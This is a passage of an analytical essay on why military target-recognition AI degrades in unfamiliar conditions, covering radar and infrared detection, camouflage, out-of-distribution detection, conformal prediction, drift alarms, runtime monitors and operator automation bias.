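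The background accounts for only part of the fall. A network given just a square around each vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, eight points better than with the whole image but 64 points below its own score in the old scenes. Ground still filled about two-thirds of the square for a vehicle of median size. The vehicles' own echoes may also have changed, since a target's radar signature depends on its surroundings as well as on the sensor, as *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes. The 96.8% may be inflated, because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical and the held-out images could well have had close copies in the training set.

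Shaya also varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. A network trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle, but averaged 58% at angles 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not improve scores. These networks trained on only 230 images of each vehicle type, and a larger set might reduce the drop.

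Filling some gaps in the training data can make a network perform worse on the rest. In another experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. It mislabeled 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the test angle with those types. It identified the 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user would probably think that it worked at that angle. In a military collection, the types without images at some angles would tend to be the enemy's newest equipment.

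Infrared detection from drones shows a smaller loss, but one that is easy to measure badly. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on three collections of infrared images, taken mostly from 40 to 120 metres up. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them. The detector scored 63.3 on test images from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar new collection, and 25.6 on a very different one filmed from 5 to 20 metres.

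Those raw differences reflect both the unfamiliarity of the new images and their difficulty. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new collections to the training data, the scores rose to 67.5 on the similar collection and 52.3 on the different one. Measured against these scores, unfamiliarity lowered performance by 16.7 and 26.7 points, respectively. A comparison with the original 63.3 would have understated the loss on the similar collection, at 12.5 points, and overstated it on the different one, at 37.7. Many reports of field failures lack a comparison with a system trained for the new conditions, so readers cannot tell whether the system was unprepared or the task was hard for any system.

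Conditions can vary enough within one war to affect performance. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image classifier on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81%, 88% and 45% of the time, and they link the differences to video quality. The test used only 289 images in total, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

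Larger models reduce the problem without removing it. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, reports that even large foundation models, which are trained on huge general datasets, perform worse on unfamiliar images, especially in specialised fields such as the military. More varied data is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to collect. Developers of driverless cars can send out more cars to film more streets, but as Defense One points out, nobody can gather data on Chinese or Russian missiles that way. Even for civilian vehicles, gathering images from five scenes for *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the dataset used in Shaya's 40-type experiments, took nearly two years.

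Developers therefore turn to simulated images, which can help a good deal even though they differ from real ones in their own ways. Eker and colleagues used a generative model to turn ordinary colour photographs of the new settings into artificial infrared images. Training on these and greyscale copies of the photographs raised the scores from 50.8 to 62.4 and from 25.6 to about 40. A military that can photograph the next battlefield in advance, even with a colour camera instead of an infrared one, could recover more than half of the performance lost in unfamiliar settings.

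### Whether the better system stays better

A buyer comparing two recognisers may have only their scores in familiar conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to rely on those scores. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. On several tasks, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line after the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. In one task, the models learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then classified images from 2016 to 2018. Each model was judged on the region of the world where it did worst, and the fit had an R² of 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect line. Models generally lost accuracy in new conditions, but a model that did better than another in familiar conditions nearly always did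 better in new ones too.

This is more useful for choosing between systems than for predicting how well either will perform. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that predicting accuracy in new conditions from the line requires knowing the line's parameters. Finding them requires first testing several models in those conditions.

The pattern also fails in some cases that resemble military ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital with different staining and imaging procedures. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than chance) and 95% on images from the new one. Their scores on the familiar hospitals were therefore almost no help in choosing between them.

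An object detector sometimes becomes more accurate in familiar conditions while becoming less accurate in unfamiliar ones. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with buses and trucks in which the researchers strengthened the link between a vehicle's colour and its category in the training data. Because the detector was learning to rely on colour, strengthening the link from 0.75 to 0.9 raised its accuracy on trucks by 4.2% on a test with the same bias and lowered it by 21% on a test without it.

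Shaya's radar results are another exception. A second network, which had first learned from about 180,000 radar images, did about as well as the original on the standard tests. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, and they were within half a point of each other on the civilian vehicles. In the new scenes, the second network scored 16.8% and the original scored 22.8%. The benchmark's official results rank the same two kinds of network in the opposite order, so the details of training seem to determine which does better, and the standard scores don't indicate which will.

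The linear relationship between models' scores on familiar and new data plausibly holds when all the models reach their scores in much the same way, but not when some can score well through a shortcut. Military datasets offer many shortcuts because they contain few vehicles and backgrounds. A buyer should probably expect scores on familiar data to predict performance on new data less well there than they did for satellite images.

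### When an enemy chooses the conditions

None of the changes that caused these drops was meant to defeat a particular system. An enemy who finds the cases that a system handles worst can make them common. The invented recogniser described earlier is right 99% of the time against open ground and 70% against cluttered ground, and it scored 97.6% on a test with few cluttered cases. If the enemy keeps all its vehicles among clutter, the score falls to 70%, although the system has not changed and the test was accurate.

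The enemy can also choose when conditions change. A force can leave its vehicles uncovered for months and then conceal them on the night of an attack. Footage from the quiet period, however much is collected, will not show how the vehicles look once the fighting starts.

Camouflage can reduce a detector's performance by changing the images it receives. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles, then tested it on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide them from several kinds of sensor. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The images were mostly close-up photographs from the ground in which the vehicles remained easy to see, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. In long-range drone images,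 the main difficulty might be finding the vehicles at all. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, speaking from experience, said that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

Decoys change what an input means, because an object that looks like a launcher may now be a dummy. This leads to more false alarms. In the earlier example with 100 targets among 10,000 objects, the detector raised 293 alarms, of which 95 were correct. If the enemy adds 300 decoys that trigger the detector as often as real targets do, it raises 285 more false alarms, and the share of correct alarms falls from 32% to 16%. Jamming degrades the input itself. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists jamming among the disturbances that a radar recogniser still has to withstand.

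ARI argues that an enemy intelligence service could study a system, find its weak points and trigger them. This is possible in principle whenever the same input always produces the same output, but the enemy must first learn how the system responds, and a military can make that harder by keeping the system secret and updating it. Camouflage also takes time and material, and a vehicle under netting and branches is less ready to move.

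Defenders can also prepare a detector for camouflage. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs. The detector trained on no real camouflaged vehicles, but its score on them rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Nearly all of the gain was on foliage and netting, which are common in the ordinary pictures that such editing models learn from. The score on multi-spectral covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9, which is within the variation between runs. It rose above 75.4 only after the researchers adjusted the editing model with 14 real examples of that camouflage. Defenders would have no such examples of a kind of concealment that nobody has photographed yet.

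## Can a system tell that it is outside the conditions it was built for?

An image recogniser could safely handle camouflage that nobody has photographed if it detected that the image was unfamiliar and passed it to a person. Engineers have several methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Each method catches some of them, but depends on assumptions that may not hold in combat.

### What a confidence score measures

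A classifier computes a number for each label it was trained on and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. The largest share, called the confidence score, shouldn't be read as the chance that the answer is right, because the shares only compare the labels on the list with one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained only to tell trucks from cars may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

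A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example that about 60% of answers with 60% confidence should be correct. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles with 90% confidence each, and 900 of the labels are right. The front then moves, and the recogniser labels another 1,000 vehicles with the same confidence but gets only 500 right. An operator who acts on every new label will make 500 mistakes instead of the expected 100. The Air Force program did worse than this, as it was right only about 25% of the time when it was 90% confident.

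Engineers can correct a badly calibrated model by dividing its raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled test cases. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) works out how this correction fails in networks that process linked data. For a raw score t,

confidence = σ(t), accuracy = σ(κt), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

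and κ depends partly on how strong the signal in the data is compared with the noise. If κ is 1, the model is calibrated. If a shift lowers κ to ½, an answer with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) is right only 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). The correct temperature has doubled, but finding the new value takes correct labels from the new conditions.

Newer models may be less prone to this. Earlier research, which *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises, found that calibration degrades when inputs differ from the training data, even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation image models stayed much better calibrated than older ones on difficult, unfamiliar photographs, with even lower calibration error than on familiar images. But the change in confidence varied from model to model, so a military would still have to check its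 own.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

An unusual-input detector takes the same image as the classifier, usually with some of the classifier's internal values, and scores how unusual the image is. If the score crosses a threshold, the system abstains, withholding its label and handing the case to a person. Some detectors flag images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Others measure how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. In both cases, the designers assume that unfamiliar objects will produce unfamiliar values inside a model that was not trained to recognise them.

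Li and colleagues tested this assumption on 14 image models. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, confidence-based detectors also accepted over 60% of the unusual ones on average. Distance-based detectors have a different weakness. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (0.537, where 0.5 is guessing), because telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

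A good result on one set of images does not reliably predict how well a detector will spot unusual images in another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on 17 image collections at the same 95% setting. Every detector missed more than 80% of the unusual images on at least one collection, and the ranking of the detectors kept reversing. One popular method performed close to chance when the normal images were satellite tiles, because the underlying model did not match any of them sharply to a text label. Requiring each image to pass two further checks cut that method's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%, but it still missed nearly a third of the unusual images.

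Another approach is to train the model on unusual examples so that it assigns them low confidence. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. Recognising objects and detecting changed conditions conflict to some extent, because a system should label a snow-covered tank as a tank but also flag the snow.

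Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can learn to detect unusual inputs in every situation. One obstacle is that normal and unusual inputs can overlap, as in the case of the pickup truck with a hidden machine gun.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that removing the overlap between normal and unusual inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. Any finite set of normal examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between normal and unusual, so a detector cannot learn where the normal inputs end. Detection becomes learnable if a fixed minimum distance separates every normal input from every unusual one. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can say in advance how many examples they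 need. These theorems concern guarantees across whole families of cases, and a detector may still do well on a particular one. But an enemy who uses decoys and camouflage is trying to remove the separation that the guarantee requires.

### What a false alert costs

The usual 95% setting means that the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. If an air-defence crew sees 2,000 normal tracks a day, that is 100 false alerts, or one every 14 minutes. If there are also ten unusual tracks and the detector catches four, the crew gets 104 alerts, of which fewer than 4% are useful. Checking them all at three minutes each takes more than five hours. Flagging only 0.5% of normal tracks would cut the false alerts to ten, but the detector would miss more of the unusual tracks. Crews may stop taking alerts seriously if nearly all of them are false.

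Designers might hope to escape this trade-off with a detector that keeps adjusting its threshold to recent traffic. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit for any such method that works without labels. Let α be the permitted false-alarm rate and π the share of recent inputs that are unusual. A method that always respects α can, in the worst case, keep only this fraction of its power to detect them:

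α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α at 5% and π at 10%, the fraction is about 34%. A new cluster of radar tracks could come from a harmless change in friendly traffic or from a new enemy weapon, and the unlabeled data can be identical in both cases.

Handing a case to a person also takes time, and the system has to do something meanwhile. A crew with six seconds between detection and launch can hardly investigate an alert. The person may have only the image that the machine could not classify. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that different kinds of unusual input get heavily overlapping scores, so the alert may not indicate what is wrong.

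### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single label with a set of possible labels, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs a trained model and labelled examples that were not used to train it.

Suppose an engineer has 99 such images of vehicles and computes an error score for each, which here is 100% minus the model's confidence in the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. If that threshold is 80%, the method keeps every label with at least 20% confidence for a new image. If the model gives 55% to "tank", 35% to "truck" and 10% to "tractor", the set is {tank, truck}. As a precaution, a system might act only when the set has one label and refer all other cases to a person.

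The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues set out the proof in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) and stress that it needs no other assumption about the data. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model will tend to produce large sets.

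Even with exchangeable cases, the 90% is only an average. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe a model that has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing about the rest. Its sets could contain the right label for every memorised case and for none of the others, and the 90% guarantee would still hold. In combat, the other 10% could be the enemy's new equipment. (If a vehicle's true type is not on the list of labels, no set can contain it.)

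A shift breaks exchangeability. Tibshirani and colleagues used the method to predict the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, with a range of values in place of a set of labels. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. The researchers could repair this by giving each old case x the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

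This likelihood ratio measures how much more common such a case is in the new conditions than in the old. Coverage returned to 90.8% with the true weights.

The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves. In a second test, they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and coverage was 91.0%. This required a large set of inputs from the new conditions, but no labels. Nobody has those inputs before a battle, so nobody can estimate the weights this way. Estimating them is also much harder for images with thousands of pixels than for inputs with five measurements.

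*KMM-CP* (2026) states two further requirements for the correction. An input must mean the same thing as it did in the old conditions, so the correction does not cover the armed farm truck. Every new input must also have been possible in the old conditions, which excludes a new kind of camouflage. Even when both requirements are met, the threshold may depend on little of the old data. For example, if only ten of 1,000 old images resemble the new conditions, those ten may carry nearly all the weight.

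The loss of coverage can be far larger than eight points. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) followed eight classification tasks in business supply chains, each with a 90% coverage target, through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 points on one task and 77.1 on another, and three tasks ended with coverage between 12% and 22%. In the worst tasks the prediction sets also became smaller, so the answers would have looked more precise to a user while being wrong more often.

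Those three models relied heavily on a single feature, a document number that rarely recurred in later data. Across 16 tasks, Lee found that such reliance predicted the loss well, which suggests that checking for it before deployment would be useful. But the relationship was strong only for models built from sequences of decision trees, and weak for neural networks, the kind of model that recognises images.

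An adaptive version of the method, which adjusts the threshold after each success or miss, restored much of the lost coverage, but for one task its sets then held roughly 340 to 410 of the 459 possible labels. The adaptive version also needs the correct answer after each prediction, which in combat may come late or never. Zhou and colleagues instead train a second model to predict where the first will fail, which requires a small labelled sample from the new conditions.

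### Alarms for gradual drift

Many slightly unusual inputs together can reveal a change in conditions that no single input would. A drift alarm compares a stream of scores, such as the classifier's confidence in each image, with a reference set from familiar conditions. It warns when the scores suggest that conditions have changed, but it does not identify which of the classifier's answers are wrong.

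One family of alarms works like a gambler who bets that something has changed. The alarm ranks each new score against the reference scores, from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, the ranks average ½. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and in the version that Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use in *WATCH*, each new rank p multiplies the stake by

1 + ε(p − ½)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and the gambler must choose it before seeing p. While conditions stay the same, no strategy can expect a profit. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, however long the alarm runs, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains. If a shift moved every rank to 0.8, a gambler with ε = 1 would multiply the stake by 1.3 each time and pass 100 after 18 inputs. That is fast for a fleet of drones photographing thousands of vehicles, but 18 incoming missiles may be the whole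 raid.

A shift in conditions takes longer to detect when it follows a long period of normal inputs, as it often would in war. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that an earlier method's typical delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal inputs. Their own method detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs. They also proved that some slowing is unavoidable for any alarm that must limit its chance of ever giving a false warning, because its delay has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the normal period's length.

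The alarm's main weakness is that it can go off when a change in conditions does no harm. Three standard drift tests flagged all eight of Lee's supply-chain tasks, including the one that lost almost nothing, and their readings were almost unrelated to the size of the loss. Prinster and colleagues' method adapts to mild changes and can distinguish new kinds of input from a change in what inputs mean, but needs correct labels to do so. Detection rates also depend on the model. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one setting caught every shift for one type of language model and 57–77% for another.

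### Limits outside the classifier

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system's proposed actions against fixed limits and can block them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests of AI because its outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. This is a reason to use a monitor, which can limit where and when a mistake does damage, although it does not solve the testing problem.

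On a loitering munition, the monitor would allow the final dive only inside a mapped area, before a set hour and against listed types of target. Engineers can write these rules by hand and test them far more thoroughly than they can test a neural network.

The limits on place and time work even if the recogniser is completely wrong, as long as the weapon's position reading is correct, which false satellite-navigation signals could prevent. They also depend on the area staying as the planners saw it, and a bus full of civilians can drive in after launch. A limit on target type is weaker, because the monitor usually has to take the type from the classifier it is supposed to check. A rule allowing fire only at missiles would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot misclassified as a missile in 2003. A check against a separate sensor would be more useful, unless the same conditions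 cause errors in both sensors.

Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A munition that finds no permitted target can fly on and crash in an empty field. But if a monitor stops a ship's gun from firing because a track looks unfamiliar, and the track is a new type of missile, the ship may be hit.

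## Why do operators trust automation too much, and sometimes too little?

A weapon that hands an unfamiliar case to its operator is safer only if the operator is paying attention, can judge the case and takes the warning seriously. Decades ago, psychologists began studying whether people can do this, mostly with pilots and plant operators. They found that long use of automation can weaken the abilities an operator needs when the automation fails.

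### Trust and reliance

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting it when it would help. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

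Lee and See attribute both overreliance and underreliance partly to trust. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may therefore trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do. If a machine's accuracy falls from 99% to 85% and the operator's trust barely changes, that trust has poor "resolution" in Lee and See's terms. Trust can also lack "specificity", as when a crew that has seen a system stop ballistic missiles assumes that it is equally good at identifying aircraft.

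Later work suggests a weaker link between trusting automation and relying on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. A commander therefore can't identify the crews who over-rely on a system by asking how much they trust it. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, argue that researchers have focused too narrowly on calibrating trust, now that automation is becoming more capable. That criticism probably matters more for staff who work with a planning tool for months than for a gun crew with seconds to act.

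### Long watches and long successes

Attention fades when nothing happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments from 1950 onwards in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Air-defence watches last much longer. Hawley quotes a message that an American general sent after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, asking how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

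Automation complacency has a different cause. The operator may be alert and busy, but checks the machine less because it has usually been right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla's president tested the company's Autopilot himself in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. His case shows that people who know a system well can still become complacent.

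*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

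After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. Without the steering and fuel tasks, they caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. So they could see the failures but had apparently stopped looking for them when they had other work to do.

This experiment compared steady with changing reliability, and some people in the steady group used a routine that was consistently poor. It therefore does not prove that highly reliable machines make operators careless, although people often cite it as proof. It was also a desktop simulation with no lives at stake. A combat crew has far stronger reasons to check the automation, but also has more tasks to attend to.

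*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, qualifies this. It covers 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and also draws on earlier reviews, which had found over-reliance among people with a single task. The difficulty of verifying the machine's answer mattered more than competing tasks. Relieving an operator of every other duty may therefore do little to reduce over-reliance if the remaining duty is to check a blurred radar image that the software has already labelled.

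### Silence and bad advice

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, as when an air-defence operator overlooks a missile that the software has not flagged. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as by approving a shot at an airliner that the software has labelled a missile.

Omission errors are hard to separate from complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias share causes in attention and decision-making. But inattention can't explain every commission error, because people sometimes have contrary evidence in front of them and still trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. For years, officials preferred to believe that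 hundreds of managers were thieves, despite substantial evidence against the software.

Older explanations attributed such errors to excessive trust and limited attention. Romeo and Conti add other factors, including professional expertise and how well the user understands AI, and describe how these interact with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who are confident in their own judgement but know little about how the model works may rely on it too much when it agrees with them and too little when it could correct them. An operator who already expects an attack is therefore less likely to catch the error when software wrongly reports one.

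An operator in the loop must approve every shot, including a wrong one, before the system can fire. But after many approvals, pressing the button may take little more thought than doing nothing.

### Taking over cold

Even an attentive operator may be unable to take over. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building what psychologists call situation awareness, which here meant knowing the state of the process, what it was likely to do next and which decisions were already under way. Someone who has only been supervising has much less of this awareness, and must act on minimal information if they take over in a hurry. The Rapier missile system has six seconds between detection and launch, which leaves the operator no time to build situation awareness.

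A good automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An image recogniser that mislabels an unfamiliar vehicle with its usual confidence gives operators no obvious sign that it has failed.

Operators' skills also decay. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct. A skilled operator who spends years supervising may start to overshoot again. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill then than during normal operation.

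The early automated plants avoided some of this because their supervisors had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations of supervisors would not have those skills. Air defence could lose skills in the same way as officers retire who learned to identify aircraft from speed, height and radio calls. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

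Researchers still disagree about how far these findings apply to experts. A meta-study of laboratory experiments concluded that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people worse off when it fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports finding no such trade-off among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the evidence for the trade-off in complex work weak. But their study had only eight crews, and each crew met a similar valve fault in all four scenarios, so the later faults can't have surprised them much. The result gives good reason to distrust precise predictions based on student volunteers, but it only weakly suggests that experts avoid the trade-off.

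### Why a more accurate machine can have a worse supervisor

People tend to be worse at catching each of a machine's errors when those errors are rarer, a pattern known as the reliability paradox. As a machine improves, checking it for the same amount of time finds fewer errors. If the machine errs in 1% of cases and each check takes a minute, a perfect checker needs an average of 100 minutes to find each error. At an error rate of 0.1%, that rises to nearly 17 hours. The operator also gets less practice at recognising errors. Someone who sees 50 cases in a watch will meet no errors in 61% of watches at the 1% error rate, and in 95% of watches at the 0.1% rate. Greater accuracy also strengthens trust, as Romeo and Conti note, which makes over-reliance more likely.

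A calculation with invented figures shows what this can do to a crew in battle. In 1,000 engagements, a machine with a 1% error rate makes ten errors. The crew catches 60% of them, so four wrong engagements go ahead. Conditions then change, the machine's error rate rises to 15%, and the hurried crew catches only 30% of the errors. In another 1,000 engagements, 105 wrong ones go ahead.

| Conditions | Machine errors in 1,000 engagements | Share the crew catches | Errors that remain |
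|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Changed, if the crew still caught as many | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| Changed, with the crew's actual catch rate | 150 | 30% | 105 |

Wrong engagements rise about 26-fold because the machine makes 15 times as many errors and the crew misses 70% of them instead of 40%, a 1.75-fold increase.

The crew's catch rate might recover as it learns of the system's errors. Romeo and Conti report that a system's first failure can sharply reduce people's trust in it, and a crew that sees several errors in an hour will presumably start checking. But a missile crew may not learn what it hit until the next day, whereas a pilot whose autopilot drifts can look at the altimeter. The 30% figure is most plausible early in a battle, before the crew learns what it hit.

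None of this makes accuracy a bad thing. Compare the machine with a cruder one that errs in 5% of familiar cases and keeps its crew alert enough to catch 80% of the errors. It leaves ten wrong engagements in every 1,000, while the better machine leaves four. Even if the better machine's crew caught nothing, it would only draw level at ten. The cruder machine can come out ahead only when conditions change. If both machines then err 15% of the time and both crews keep their habits, the cruder one leaves 30 wrong engagements and the better one 105. If q is the share of engagements fought in changed conditions, the two do equally well when

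4(1 − q) + 105q = 10(1 − q) + 30q

which gives q ≈ 7.4%. Above about one engagement in 14, the cruder machine is safer overall. This depends on the two machines becoming equally bad, and Miller and colleagues found that models that were better in familiar conditions usually stayed better in new ones. It also assumes that the cruder machine's crew stays alert under pressure. A buyer should still want the crew's catch rate measured alongside the machine's accuracy, since neither determines the other.

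### When the same clutter misleads the machine and the crew

Multiplying the machine's error rate by the crew's miss rate gives the rate of uncaught errors only if the miss rate is measured on cases in which the machine errs. Those cases are seldom typical. Jamming that disrupts the software also puts false marks on the operator's screen, and clutter that hides a vehicle from image-recognition software also hides it from a person looking at the same image. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track in one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and the crew had to act on what the system reported.

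Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of engagements take place under heavy jamming. The machine errs in 1% of clear engagements and 20% of jammed ones. The crew misses 10% of these errors in clear conditions and 60% under jamming. Averaged over all engagements, the machine's error rate is 2.9% and the crew's miss rate is 15%. Multiplying those averages predicts about four wrong engagements in 1,000.

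The actual number is about 13. In 1,000 engagements the machine makes 9 errors in the clear and 20 under jamming, and the crew misses about one of the 9 and 12 of the 20. In general, the shortfall in the simple estimate is

q(1 − q)(m₂ − m₁)(c₂ − c₁)

where q is the share of jammed engagements, m₁ and m₂ are the machine's error rates in clear and jammed conditions, and c₁ and c₂ are the crew's miss rates. Here it comes to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.5, or 0.86%, which is the missing nine wrong engagements. The shortfall disappears only if jamming leaves either the machine or the crew unaffected.

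This happens even if the machine and the crew err independently within each kind of engagement. In practice their errors are probably linked, because the operator usually sees the machine's label before judging a track, and a wrong label can affect how the operator reads an ambiguous one.

By the same numbers, a drill that spreads errors evenly across all engagements will overstate how well a crew catches them in battle. The crew will miss 15% of the errors in the drill but 44% in battle, where the machine's errors cluster under jamming. A second person at the same screen will share much of this weakness, so information that reaches the crew by another route, such as a call from an air-traffic controller or a camera that the jamming doesn't affect, can be more useful.

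### False alarms and the price of distrust

People can also learn to ignore a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger was. Designers tend to choose a sensitive setting because a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm. If most alarms are false, operators respond slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier research in which a person with an alarm did better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate was fairly low.

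Operators stop acting on an alarm after too many false alarms. If it has often failed to sound for real problems, they keep checking the raw data even when it is silent, which leaves less time for other work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

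Operators can have good reason to distrust automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, because operators who keep their skills know they can take over. A crew that has watched a system mislabel friendly aircraft all week also has evidence about its reliability that the designers may not have.

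Whether to overrule a machine depends on how its accuracy compares with the operator's in the present conditions. Suppose an operator can tell friend from enemy correctly 90% of the time and the machine 99%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 11 times in 12:

(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 92%

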